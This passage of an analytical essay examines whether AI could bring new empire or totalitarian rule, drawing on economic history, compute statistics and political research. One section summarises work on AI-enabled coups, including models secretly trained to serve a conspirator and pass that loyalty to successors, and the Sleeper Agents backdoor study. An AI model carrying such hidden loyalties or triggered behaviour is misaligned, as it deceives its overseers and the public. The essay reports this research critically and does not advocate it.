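4. The leader uses this position to command or exploit them.

Two official bodies have compared the rise of AI with the nineteenth century, though mainly in terms of incomes. Historians call the earlier split between industrial countries and the rest the Great Divergence, a phrase that Kenneth Pomeranz made famous. *The Next Great Divergence*, a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report on AI and inequality between countries, finds that two in three people already use AI tools in some high-income economies, against about 5% in many low-income countries. A UNDP article of January 2026 describes two gaps. The capability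 gap is in who can build and use AI, when roughly a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are still offline. The vulnerability gap is in who is harmed by it, such as countries with weak power grids that host data centres for foreign firms and receive little of the profit.

The article understates the income gap between regions in 1800 by putting it at almost nothing. In Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, western Europe's income per head was already about twice Asia's in 1820. By 1913 it was about five times Asia's, excluding Japan.

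The United States government is less worried. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the president's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second divergence and presents American dominance in AI, including "global dominance through technology exports", as the administration's aim. The administration's policy goal is thus partly what UNDP treats as a danger to poor countries. The paper also reports that the European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, and that its private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 was about $50 billion, against more than $470 billion in the United States.

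Neither document predicts empire, and a gap in income doesn't amount to one. Switzerland became rich without ruling anybody.

### Who has the computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part of the AI lead to measure, because it depends on chips that someone has to make, ship and plug in. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Council of Economic Advisers put the US share at 74% as of May 2025, using a dataset that covered only 10 to 20% of the world's computing clusters. The two US figures roughly agree, though the newer one relies on customs records.

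Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Any modern counterpart to the East India Company would have to come from a similarly small group of firms, although none of these five has an army and all are subject to American courts.

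China is trying to make its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China also gets chips through smuggling. Epoch's middle estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about a third of China's total.

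Europe's plans are large by its own standards. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. Its AI Continent Action Plan, published that April, set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only around 5% of the world's compute in 2031. Tripling capacity would not increase Europe's share if other regions build just as fast.

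### What a lead is worth

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 3% a year while the other, thanks to AI, grows at 20%. After ten years the slower economy is 1.03¹⁰ = 1.34 times its original size and the faster one is 1.20¹⁰ = 6.19 times, so the leader is about 4.6 times as large. By Maddison's figures, the ratio of western Europe's income per head to Asia's rose by a factor of about 2.5 over the 93 years from 1820 to 1913.

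Growth of 20% a year is a strong assumption, because no large economy has kept it up for a decade. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI will raise output over ten years. They run from about 1%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 45%, the top of a range from researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. Even 45% over ten years adds less than four percentage points a year, and would leave the leader only 1.45 times as large as a country that gained nothing from AI. All these estimates assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. A 2001 model by Robin Hanson gives growth of 45% a year if AI can do every human task. A fourfold gap within a decade therefore depends on AI that replaces most human work, and on the other country failing to get it.

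The leader's advantage depends heavily on how long the other country takes to get the technology. If the other country grows at 3% a year until then and at 20% afterwards, the ratio between the two economies stops growing once it has the technology. With a delay of *T* years, the leader ends up (1.20 ÷ 1.03)ᵀ times as large.

| Delay before the second economy also grows at 20% | Leader's size relative to it |
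|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.05 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 2.1 times |
| 10 years | 4.6 times |

The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Judging by these numbers alone, nobody is close to building an empire through a lead in models.

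The numbers probably overstate how good the open models are. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced most of its public questions with private ones, which developers cannot train on. The gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the change by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 12-point gap counted a model whose weights its developer had promised but not yet released, and the best open models already available were 26 points behind.

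A model that is free to download can also be useless without the hardware to run it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Tom's Hardware's account of a report by the browser maker Mozilla, gives the example of Kimi K3, which takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs 64 or more specialised chips in Mozilla's recommended setup. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top score.

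Economic growth also requires firms to put good models to use. Factories took decades to make good use of electricity, and a country where 5% of people use AI will take longer to reorganise its firms around it than a country where two thirds do. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this delay to the gap between cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, which stays the same in seconds but grows in metres. In the post's central scenario, slow adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be. The row for four months may therefore fit China fairly well, and the row for ten years could fit Malawi.

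People in poor countries can still become a good deal better off, even while their countries' bargaining position gets worse. UNDP estimates in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), its announcement of the report, that AI could raise annual growth in Asia and the Pacific by about two percentage points.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others if it chooses. People usually imagine a military lead. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking a treaty.

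His argument begins with a change in how growth works. Today, being twice as rich doesn't make a country grow faster, so countries' relative sizes stay the same. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on making more of them, and its growth rate rises as its economy gets bigger. Davidson uses a simple equation in which output after *t* years is *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting size and *k* is a constant. If one country starts twice as large as another, the smaller one's output has only doubled by the time the larger one's approaches infinity. Real economies would hit physical limits long before that, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

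Davidson then raises objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so faster growth would go to a trading bloc rather than a single country, and the other countries could together outgrow a leader that had less than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would take America to about 70%. A share of 25% can't rise eightfold, so the calculation works only if the increase applies to the ratio of America's output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The eightfold figure is also high, since Maddison's estimates have Britain's share rising from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870. Applying that rise to the ratio in the same way would leave the United States barely above half.

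Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all others. Spies, hackers and defectors spread ideas, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell to foreign customers. He imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories, which would leave the new machines in Germany. To outgrow everyone, a leading country would have to block many profitable sales and accept lower income for a while. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. China could lead a bloc of its own. He is unsure whether copying would stop a leader from producing more than 90% of world output.

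A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help rivals keep up, because leaks and espionage move at human speed and AI-driven research would move faster. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everybody, unless others attacked or blockaded it. RAND, the American research organisation, describes a similar split among analysts. Some expect rivals to catch up eventually and disagree only about how fast, while others think the leader could permanently prevent them from catching up, an outcome known as lock-in. Davidson describes how this could happen through expansion into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest during a temporary lead could keep its position indefinitely.

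Davidson's threshold of half the world's output looks too strict for the question of empire. Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people when it produced around a tenth of the world's output. It never had a decisive strategic advantage over France or Germany, but it still conquered Burma. A country only modestly ahead of its main rivals could therefore have an overwhelming advantage over most of the world's states.

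### From wealth to force

Harari told The Week that "with AI, all armies are obsolete", because autonomous drones, ships and tanks will beat existing forces. This is wrong about 2026, and as a forecast it depends on one side having such weapons while the other does not, as at Omdurman. Small drones are cheap and spread fast, which favours weaker states, and the same is true of some hacking tools. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

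A short lead could matter more if AI speeds up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the last century's discoveries all happen in the decade after 1925, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. At ten times the normal pace, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of ordinary progress. Getting the machine gun three years late made little difference to many armies, but in 1945 a three-year lead was enough to make one country the only one with atomic bombs.

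Domination can also begin without a battle. Egypt borrowed heavily from European lenders and went bankrupt in 1876. British and French officials took charge of its finances, Egyptians resisted, and in 1882 Britain invaded and stayed. A government whose tax office, hospitals and army ran on foreign AI might be in a similar position. The supplier could raise prices, read the data or threaten to cut off the service. But Egypt could not switch lenders once it was bankrupt, whereas a government today can often switch AI models in weeks. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers protects other countries as long as neither falls far behind.

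### Chokepoints, bombs and borders

No country can build advanced AI alone. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. This gives smaller states some power over the leading country, which the colonies of the 1890s never had over Britain. But it also gives power to any country that can put pressure on these firms, and so far the United States has used that power most. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies as the United States. China can respond by restricting mineral exports, since it produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which some chips require.

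Nuclear weapons are a stronger barrier to conquest. Nine states have them, including some fairly poor ones, whereas none of the peoples whom Europeans colonised could threaten to destroy London or Paris. India has had the bomb for decades, so Harari's warning to India is misleading if he means anything like the British conquest. AI might weaken deterrence, for example by finding missile submarines, and fear of that could tempt a state into preventive war, but nobody knows whether AI can find them reliably. Deterrence does little against economic pressure, because nobody would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over the price of a software licence. It also does not directly protect the great majority of countries, which have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally's promise to use them.

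Most states today rely on a norm against conquest, which the United Nations Charter made law in 1945. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), counted about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, and about one every four years after 1948. The political scientist Dan Altman replies that conquest has changed more than it has disappeared. States now tend to seize small areas quickly and bet that the victim won't fight to get them back.

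The balance of power has helped sustain the norm against conquest. In 1991 a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. No coalition has done the same for Ukraine, because Russia has nuclear weapons. If AI made one state much stronger than any coalition, the norm would depend mainly on that state's restraint. The norm also doesn't cover the kind of dependence that Egypt fell into before 1882, which involved no change of borders.

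### If nobody needs the labour

Colonial rulers wanted people as well as territory. Leopold's agents needed villagers to tap rubber, and Indian peasants' taxes paid for the British army. AI and robots that did this work more cheaply would take away that motive. Harari told The Week that if AI made clothes cheaper to produce in the United States or Europe, millions of textile workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh would lose their jobs. A rich country that could make its clothes this way would have less reason to rule Bangladesh or to buy from it.

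Land, minerals, energy and military bases would still be worth having, and AI would make some of them more valuable. But people whose work nobody needs cannot put pressure on a foreign ruler by withholding it. Colonies where settlers wanted the land and had little use for the inhabitants' labour are a grim precedent. In Tasmania, violence and disease killed nearly all of the Aboriginal population within a few decades of British settlement. Forced labour in the Congo was also murderous, but King Leopold's agents lost rubber when villagers died or fled, so villagers could sometimes put pressure on them by hiding in the forest.

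## Totalitarian rule, its industrial roots and what AI would change

Leopold's agents depended on villagers who could run away, and the dictators of the twentieth century depended on soldiers, clerks, informers and railway workers. Industry could have helped these dictators in two ways. It could have caused grievance by costing people their livelihoods or standing, which led some of them to turn to extremists. It could also have given rulers more capacity, because radio, card files, railways and mass parties allowed them to persuade, watch and punish far more people than any earlier tyrant could reach. The distinction matters for AI, which might give a government the means to control people even if everyone kept their jobs.

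### Why Russia and China, and not Britain

Industrialisation did not by itself produce totalitarian rule. Britain, the first country to industrialise, did so without turning communist or fascist, as did the United States and the Scandinavian countries. Marx expected revolution in the most industrial countries, but communists took power in Russia in 1917, when about four in five people were peasants, and in China in 1949, when industry employed only a small share of workers. Germany, however, was one of the world's leading industrial economies when Hitler became chancellor, which makes it hard to rule out industry as a cause altogether.

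The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who had fled both the Bolsheviks and the Nazis, explained the pattern by when countries industrialised. In his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, he argued that latecomers can import the newest machinery, so they grow in a sudden spurt and favour large plants and heavy industry. But they lack the savings and entrepreneurs that Britain had built up slowly. In Germany the big banks made up for this lack, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state did so by taxing the peasants heavily. Gerschenkron thought the strain of Russia's long delay led to revolution, which then gave power to a dictatorship most Russians opposed.

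The sociologist Barrington Moore looked instead at landlords and peasants. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), he argued that parliamentary democracy followed where merchants and manufacturers grew strong enough to break or absorb the landed aristocracy, as in England. In Germany and Japan, merchants and manufacturers were weaker and allied themselves with the landlords, so modernisation came from above and ended in fascism. In Russia and China, the landlords neither modernised farming nor kept the peasants' loyalty, so the peasants destroyed the old order and communists took over.

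Moore deliberately left out small countries, so he said little about Scandinavia. Gregory Luebbert, a political scientist, covered the region in *Liberalism, Fascism, or Social Democracy* (1991). Scandinavian socialists allied with family farmers, whereas socialists in Germany and Italy had tried to organise farm labourers, which pushed farm owners to the right. Denmark's Social Democrats reached their deal with the farmers' party on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor.

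None of these accounts explains dictatorship by machinery alone. Gerschenkron's comes closest, and it places the danger in countries trying to catch up by force, not in the leading country. Applied to AI, it would place the danger less in the United States than in governments that fear falling behind it. But Denmark and Sweden also industrialised late and did not become dictatorships, so industrialising late cannot be enough to cause one.

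### Machines, budgets and the fear of socialism

The clearest evidence that a machine caused unrest comes from rural England. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five. In 1830 labourers began burning barns and smashing machines in the Captain Swing riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines, then compared their locations with records of more than 3,000 riots. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those where machines had spread.

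That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and Britain's heavy clay was bad for wheat, so parishes with lighter soil had more machines for reasons unrelated to politics. They also had more riots in 1830–32, though not in the decades before. This method implies about 6.5 extra riots per machine, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger estimate is hard to take literally because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Part of the gap probably comes from missing records. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertised one, so each recorded machine represents several real ones.

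Even here, machines alone didn't cause the riots. The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, and it was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, which needs dry forest as well as a match. The government sent troops, and courts passed 252 death sentences. But the unrest helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote.

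In Germany the Nazi vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while unemployment rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. The unemployed mostly didn't vote for Hitler, however. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research finding that unemployed workers leaned towards the Communists, or in Protestant areas the Social Democrats. People slightly better off, who had more to lose from tax rises and spending cuts, seem to have favoured the Nazis. The United States had mass unemployment in the same years without a comparable turn to extremists.

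Galofré-Vilà and colleagues studied austerity instead. Between 1930 and 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree, partly because he hoped visible suffering would persuade other countries to end Germany's war reparations. The cuts hit some cities harder because they had relied more on money from the national government. Across four elections and about a hundred cities, a fall in city spending of one standard deviation (a measure of how much values typically vary) was associated with a rise in the Nazi vote of about 0.4 standard deviations. Neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border showed a similar pattern. Where health spending fell furthest, more people died and the Nazis gained more votes. City unemployment had no consistent effect on the Nazi vote once the researchers accounted for austerity.

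Italy's fascists came to power earlier, after a war and before the Depression. Russo (2020), in *World War I and the Rise of Fascism in Italy*, found that municipalities that had lost a larger share of their soldiers gave Mussolini more votes in 1924. Acemoglu, De Feo, Russo and colleagues (2020), in *War, Socialism and the Rise of Fascism*, propose that fear of socialism explains the link. Towns with more war dead voted more heavily for the Socialists in 1919, and this frightened landowners and conservatives into backing the Fascists.

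To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues used war casualties to isolate the part of the Socialist vote that did not reflect a town's earlier politics. Casualties were unrelated to a long list of prewar political and economic conditions. Where casualties had raised the Socialist vote, Fascists later opened more branches, committed more violence and won more votes, taking them from other right-wing parties rather than from the Socialists. The method works only if war deaths did not also strengthen fascism directly. The researchers found no consistent support for fascism among veterans and no sign of stronger nationalism in the places with the most dead, which makes their explanation more likely. Landowners' associations also played an important part, much as Moore would have expected.

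So only the English study traces unrest to a machine, and that unrest led to a wider franchise. The German study points to a government's choices during a depression, and the Italian one to war and the fear of revolution. Industry was a less direct cause in both cases. It made the First World War far more destructive, and it created many of the wage earners whom socialists organised, although many of Italy's Socialists were farm labourers. Grievance therefore gives only indirect support to premise 2 of Harari's argument, that industry was among the causes of the disasters.

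### What industry gave the dictators

Industry is easier to connect with the dictators' capacity to control, deport and kill people. Stalin's government introduced internal passports in 1932 and used railways to deport entire peoples. The Nazi state used population registers to find Jews and trains to send them to the death camps.

These systems still needed enormous numbers of people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and perhaps 180,000 informers, or one person for every 60 inhabitants. The Gestapo had only about 30,000 employees at its height and relied on ordinary Germans to denounce their neighbours. Most people also kept some privacy because the state could not process all the paperwork that watching them would have produced. Harari says in The Rich Roll Podcast's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024) that the KGB could never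 have followed 200 million Soviet citizens around, and that if it had, the daily reports would have piled up in Moscow with nobody to read them.

Radio is the only tool whose political effect researchers have measured closely. Goebbels claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, tested this by calculating signal strength in each town from the transmitters' position and power. Control over the programmes changed in 1929, when the democratic government added political news that favoured itself and kept the Nazis off the air, and again in January 1933, when Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations.

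Radio reduced the Nazi vote before 1933. Adena and colleagues estimate that without it the party would have won 22.3% in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, in the last partly free election, five weeks of Nazi broadcasts accounted for about 2.9 percentage points of the party's 43.9%. Goebbels was therefore wrong to credit radio with bringing his party to power, though it did help the party stay there. Later broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews, mainly in towns with a long history of antisemitism, but backfired where people had historically been less hostile.

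These results count against any claim that a communication technology favours tyranny by nature. The same transmitters helped the republic until its opponents controlled them. The results also fit Harari's own example of Myanmar. He says Facebook's algorithms spread conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority there in the 2010s, but acknowledges that deep hatred of the group already existed.

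### Automation, jobs and votes

Modern studies provide evidence that automation changes how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, and found that people whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. In a 2018 study of the 2016 American presidential election, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found more support for Donald Trump in places that had installed more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election. Those three states decided the election and were extremely close, so a small effect was enough to change the result.

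New technology can also have the opposite effect. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers as their industries adopted computers, and found that the workers who gained from the change, who were the larger group, became more likely to vote for the party in government. Votes for a radical party also need not lead to totalitarian rule. Such parties have entered several European governments since the 1990s and left office after losing elections.

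The labour figures for late 2026 are nothing like those of 1932. HRD America reported in December that American unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to figures Fortune published in December. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

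These figures could miss a good deal, because a firm that stops hiring graduates lays nobody off, and companies can cut jobs because of AI without mentioning it. Companies can also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. If Germans with something to lose were more open to the Nazis than Germans who had already lost their jobs, office workers who keep their jobs but fear for their status may matter more to politics than the unemployment rate. AI threatens this kind of work, but nobody has yet shown that it has radicalised office workers.

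The speed of the change would also matter. Caprettini and Voth note that recent automation has mostly spread gradually and affected small parts of the workforce, such as telephone operators, while threshing machines took away the main winter work of the largest occupation in most English counties. AI that could replace most human labour would be closer to the threshing machine, but displaced workers would have no equivalent of Lancashire's factories to move to. Whether discontent then turned into dictatorship would depend partly on how governments treated the people who lost out, as it did under Brüning.

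### Cheap surveillance

A government could now afford to have AI read all the reports that pile up unread in Harari's story. If each of 200 million people generated a 500-word report every day, the total would be 100 billion words, or roughly 133 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. By 2025 some small commercial models cost about 10 cents per million tokens read. At that price, reading everything would cost around $13,000 a day, or about $5 million a year, far less than the Stasi spent on watching 16 million people.

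It is easier to read a report on someone than to judge whether that person is guilty. If one person in 10,000 is plotting against the government, a population of 200 million contains 20,000 plotters. A system that judges 99% of people correctly would catch 19,800 of them but also accuse about 2 million innocent people, so only about one accusation in a hundred would be right. That would make the system useless to a court that cared about innocence, but a dictator might not mind. Stalin's police arrested people to fill quotas. Punishing so many innocent people does, however, weaken the reason to obey, because loyal citizens risk punishment too.

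In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues tested whether surveillance of this kind works. They matched Chinese government contracts for facial-recognition software with news reports of local protests. After unrest, local police bought more of the software. To see whether it reduced later protests, the researchers used the weather, which affects people's willingness to protest. Good protest weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The firms that won police contracts then released about 49% more software products over two years, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation supported each other in this case, although economists have often assumed that repression discourages innovation.

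The results are limited because censors may keep protests out of the news, so fewer reports need not mean fewer protests. Surveillance also doesn't always prevent protest. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police used phone data and facial recognition to trace participants, but the protests still changed policy, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

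Chinese companies also sell these systems abroad. In a later paper, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. Language models can also monitor what people write. In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The people behind the accounts claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services.

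Harari's main example is Iran, where he says cameras recognise women driving without a headscarf and the state texts them within half a second to say it has impounded their car. United Nations investigators confirmed in March 2025 that Iran used facial recognition and drones to enforce its dress code. They also described a phone app, Nazer, through which police and approved members of the public report women's number plates. The system therefore still relies partly on willing informers. Large numbers of women have gone out unveiled despite it.

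AI may also change persuasion. Harari argues that Hitler could force people to listen to the radio but could not form a close relationship with each listener, while AI can "mass produce intimacy". In three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI could shift political opinions, but tailoring them to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models worked by giving people many factual claims, which were also less often true. Short experiments cannot show what months of friendship with a chatbot would do, but so far the danger seems to come more from the volume of unreliable claims than from intimacy.

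### Taking power without many helpers

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 East Germans marched past armed police and troops who did not shoot. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might seem a sensible way to save money or lives, but a drone army built to follow its commander would lack the conscience and family ties that can lead soldiers to refuse orders to fire on a crowd.

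A conspirator inside an AI company could also train a model to behave normally while secretly serving him. If that model then helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might later put several generations of such systems into its army and ministries without knowing about their hidden loyalty. Some evidence suggests this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the larger models.

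The third possibility that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is exclusive access. If a few people controlled AI far more capable than anyone else's, they could run huge numbers of copies as hackers, weapons designers and political strategists. A conspiracy that once required thousands of skilled people, any of whom might expose it, could then require only a few. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include company executives among the potential plotters, along with generals and presidents, because executives may have access before any government does.

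The 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* argues that the Industrial Revolution allowed democracies to flourish because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use the new technology and stay competitive. AI that did the work itself would remove that need, and with it much of workers' bargaining power. The history is only partly right, because industrial states needed educated citizens but could function for decades without giving them political freedom. Nazi Germany had a highly educated population, and the Soviet Union taught most of its people to read while keeping them powerless.

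A coup of this kind would face several obstacles. No army can yet replace most of its soldiers with machines. The plotters would need AI clearly better than their opponents', and any one developer's lead over its rivals is currently a matter of months. A secret loyalty in the AI would also have to go undetected by people looking for it. These obstacles make such a coup unlikely soon, but most of them could weaken as AI takes on more military and government work. A legal path could be easier than a violent one, since an elected leader who filled the civil service with obedient AI would not need to use force.

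### How strong the checks are in 2026

This would be easier for a leader where the legislature, courts and press were already weak. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to score countries, has measured a broad decline. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and reports the following changes over twenty years.

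| Measure | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries where freedom of expression is getting worse | 7 | 44 |
| Share of the world's people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

Nord and colleagues classify the United States as no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. They find that Congress's score for limiting the president fell by a third on V-Dem's scale in 2025, while American elections stayed largely unaffected. Media censorship is the most common method among the 44 countries becoming more autocratic, and 32 of them use it.

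Some of these numbers sound worse than they are. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so its reclassification by V-Dem as an autocracy accounts for most of the rise from 50% to 74%. When countries are weighted equally instead of by population, democracy is back to its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less decline than expert scores do. Autocracy is also not the same as totalitarianism. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, observes that the present wave is slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century, according to Re: Russia.

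According to V-Dem, the level of democracy that the average person lives under peaked in 2003, the year before Facebook began, and had been falling for almost two decades when ChatGPT appeared. Social media algorithms and AI, which Harari blames for much of the crisis of democracy, therefore did not start the decline, though algorithms may have made it worse. Like radio in Germany, AI is arriving while checks on power are weakening for other reasons.

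### Rule that might not end

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states had been weakest when leaders died. Stalin's and Mao's successors believed less fervently, feared for their own safety, and relaxed the system. Better surveillance could help a regime choose loyal successors, and longer lives for leaders could delay the succession. Caplan also thought the example of richer and freer countries undermined totalitarian rule, so he most feared a single world government, which would have no such countries outside it. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a worldwide totalitarian state that lasts a thousand years or more.

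Advanced AI could solve the problem of succession more thoroughly. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Every human institution drifts, because its members die and their replacements understand the founder's wishes differently. An AI system's goals are stored as data, which engineers can copy exactly and compare with backups to find and correct errors. A ruler could in principle leave behind a system that enforced his rules as he had understood them, and officials could consult it whenever a new case came up. If the system also controlled the army and the economy, no later generation would have the means to change course. This would be the strongest form of lock-in, and many people call the political version "stable totalitarianism".

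The argument holds only if the AI keeps the goals it was given for centuries and no outside rival is strong enough to defeat the regime. Both conditions are hard to meet, and developers cannot yet reliably make models behave as intended for even a single product cycle. But a regime can last for decades without meeting either condition. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 across three generations, longer than the Soviet Union existed, with hardly any advanced technology. It has survived by sealing its borders, building nuclear weapons and getting help from China. Caplan's argument about outside influence still applies there, because North Koreans who see South Korean television have a reason to doubt what they hear at home.

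### What a dictator cannot find out

The best-known reason to expect dictatorships to fail is Harari's account of the Soviet Union, in which the centre was overloaded with information and nobody could correct it. In a democracy, he told the Rich Roll Podcast, many centres exchange information and make their own decisions. AI could clearly relieve the overload. Harari wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2018 that it might turn the concentration of information in one place from the great handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships into their decisive advantage.

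But officials also sent the centre false reports, such as the invented harvest figures of the Great Leap Forward. Faster computers would have added up these figures sooner without correcting them. Sensors can expose some false reports. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. A dictator could use the same images to catch officials who inflate their figures. That would have helped Mao only if he had wanted to know the truth, and in 1959 he punished his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for telling him about the failures.

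Citizens, like officials, hide information from the government. The political scientist Eddie Yang has argued that repression spoils the data used to train a government's AI, because frightened people stop writing what they think. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, he found that AI was less accurate at spotting forbidden material where there had been more past censorship. Its accuracy fell furthest in a crisis, when people said what they meant and the government most needed to understand them. Adding data from free countries improved its accuracy. A worldwide dictatorship would have no free countries to supply such data, so its AI might grow worse at recognising dissent, though the dictatorship would also have fewer enemies.

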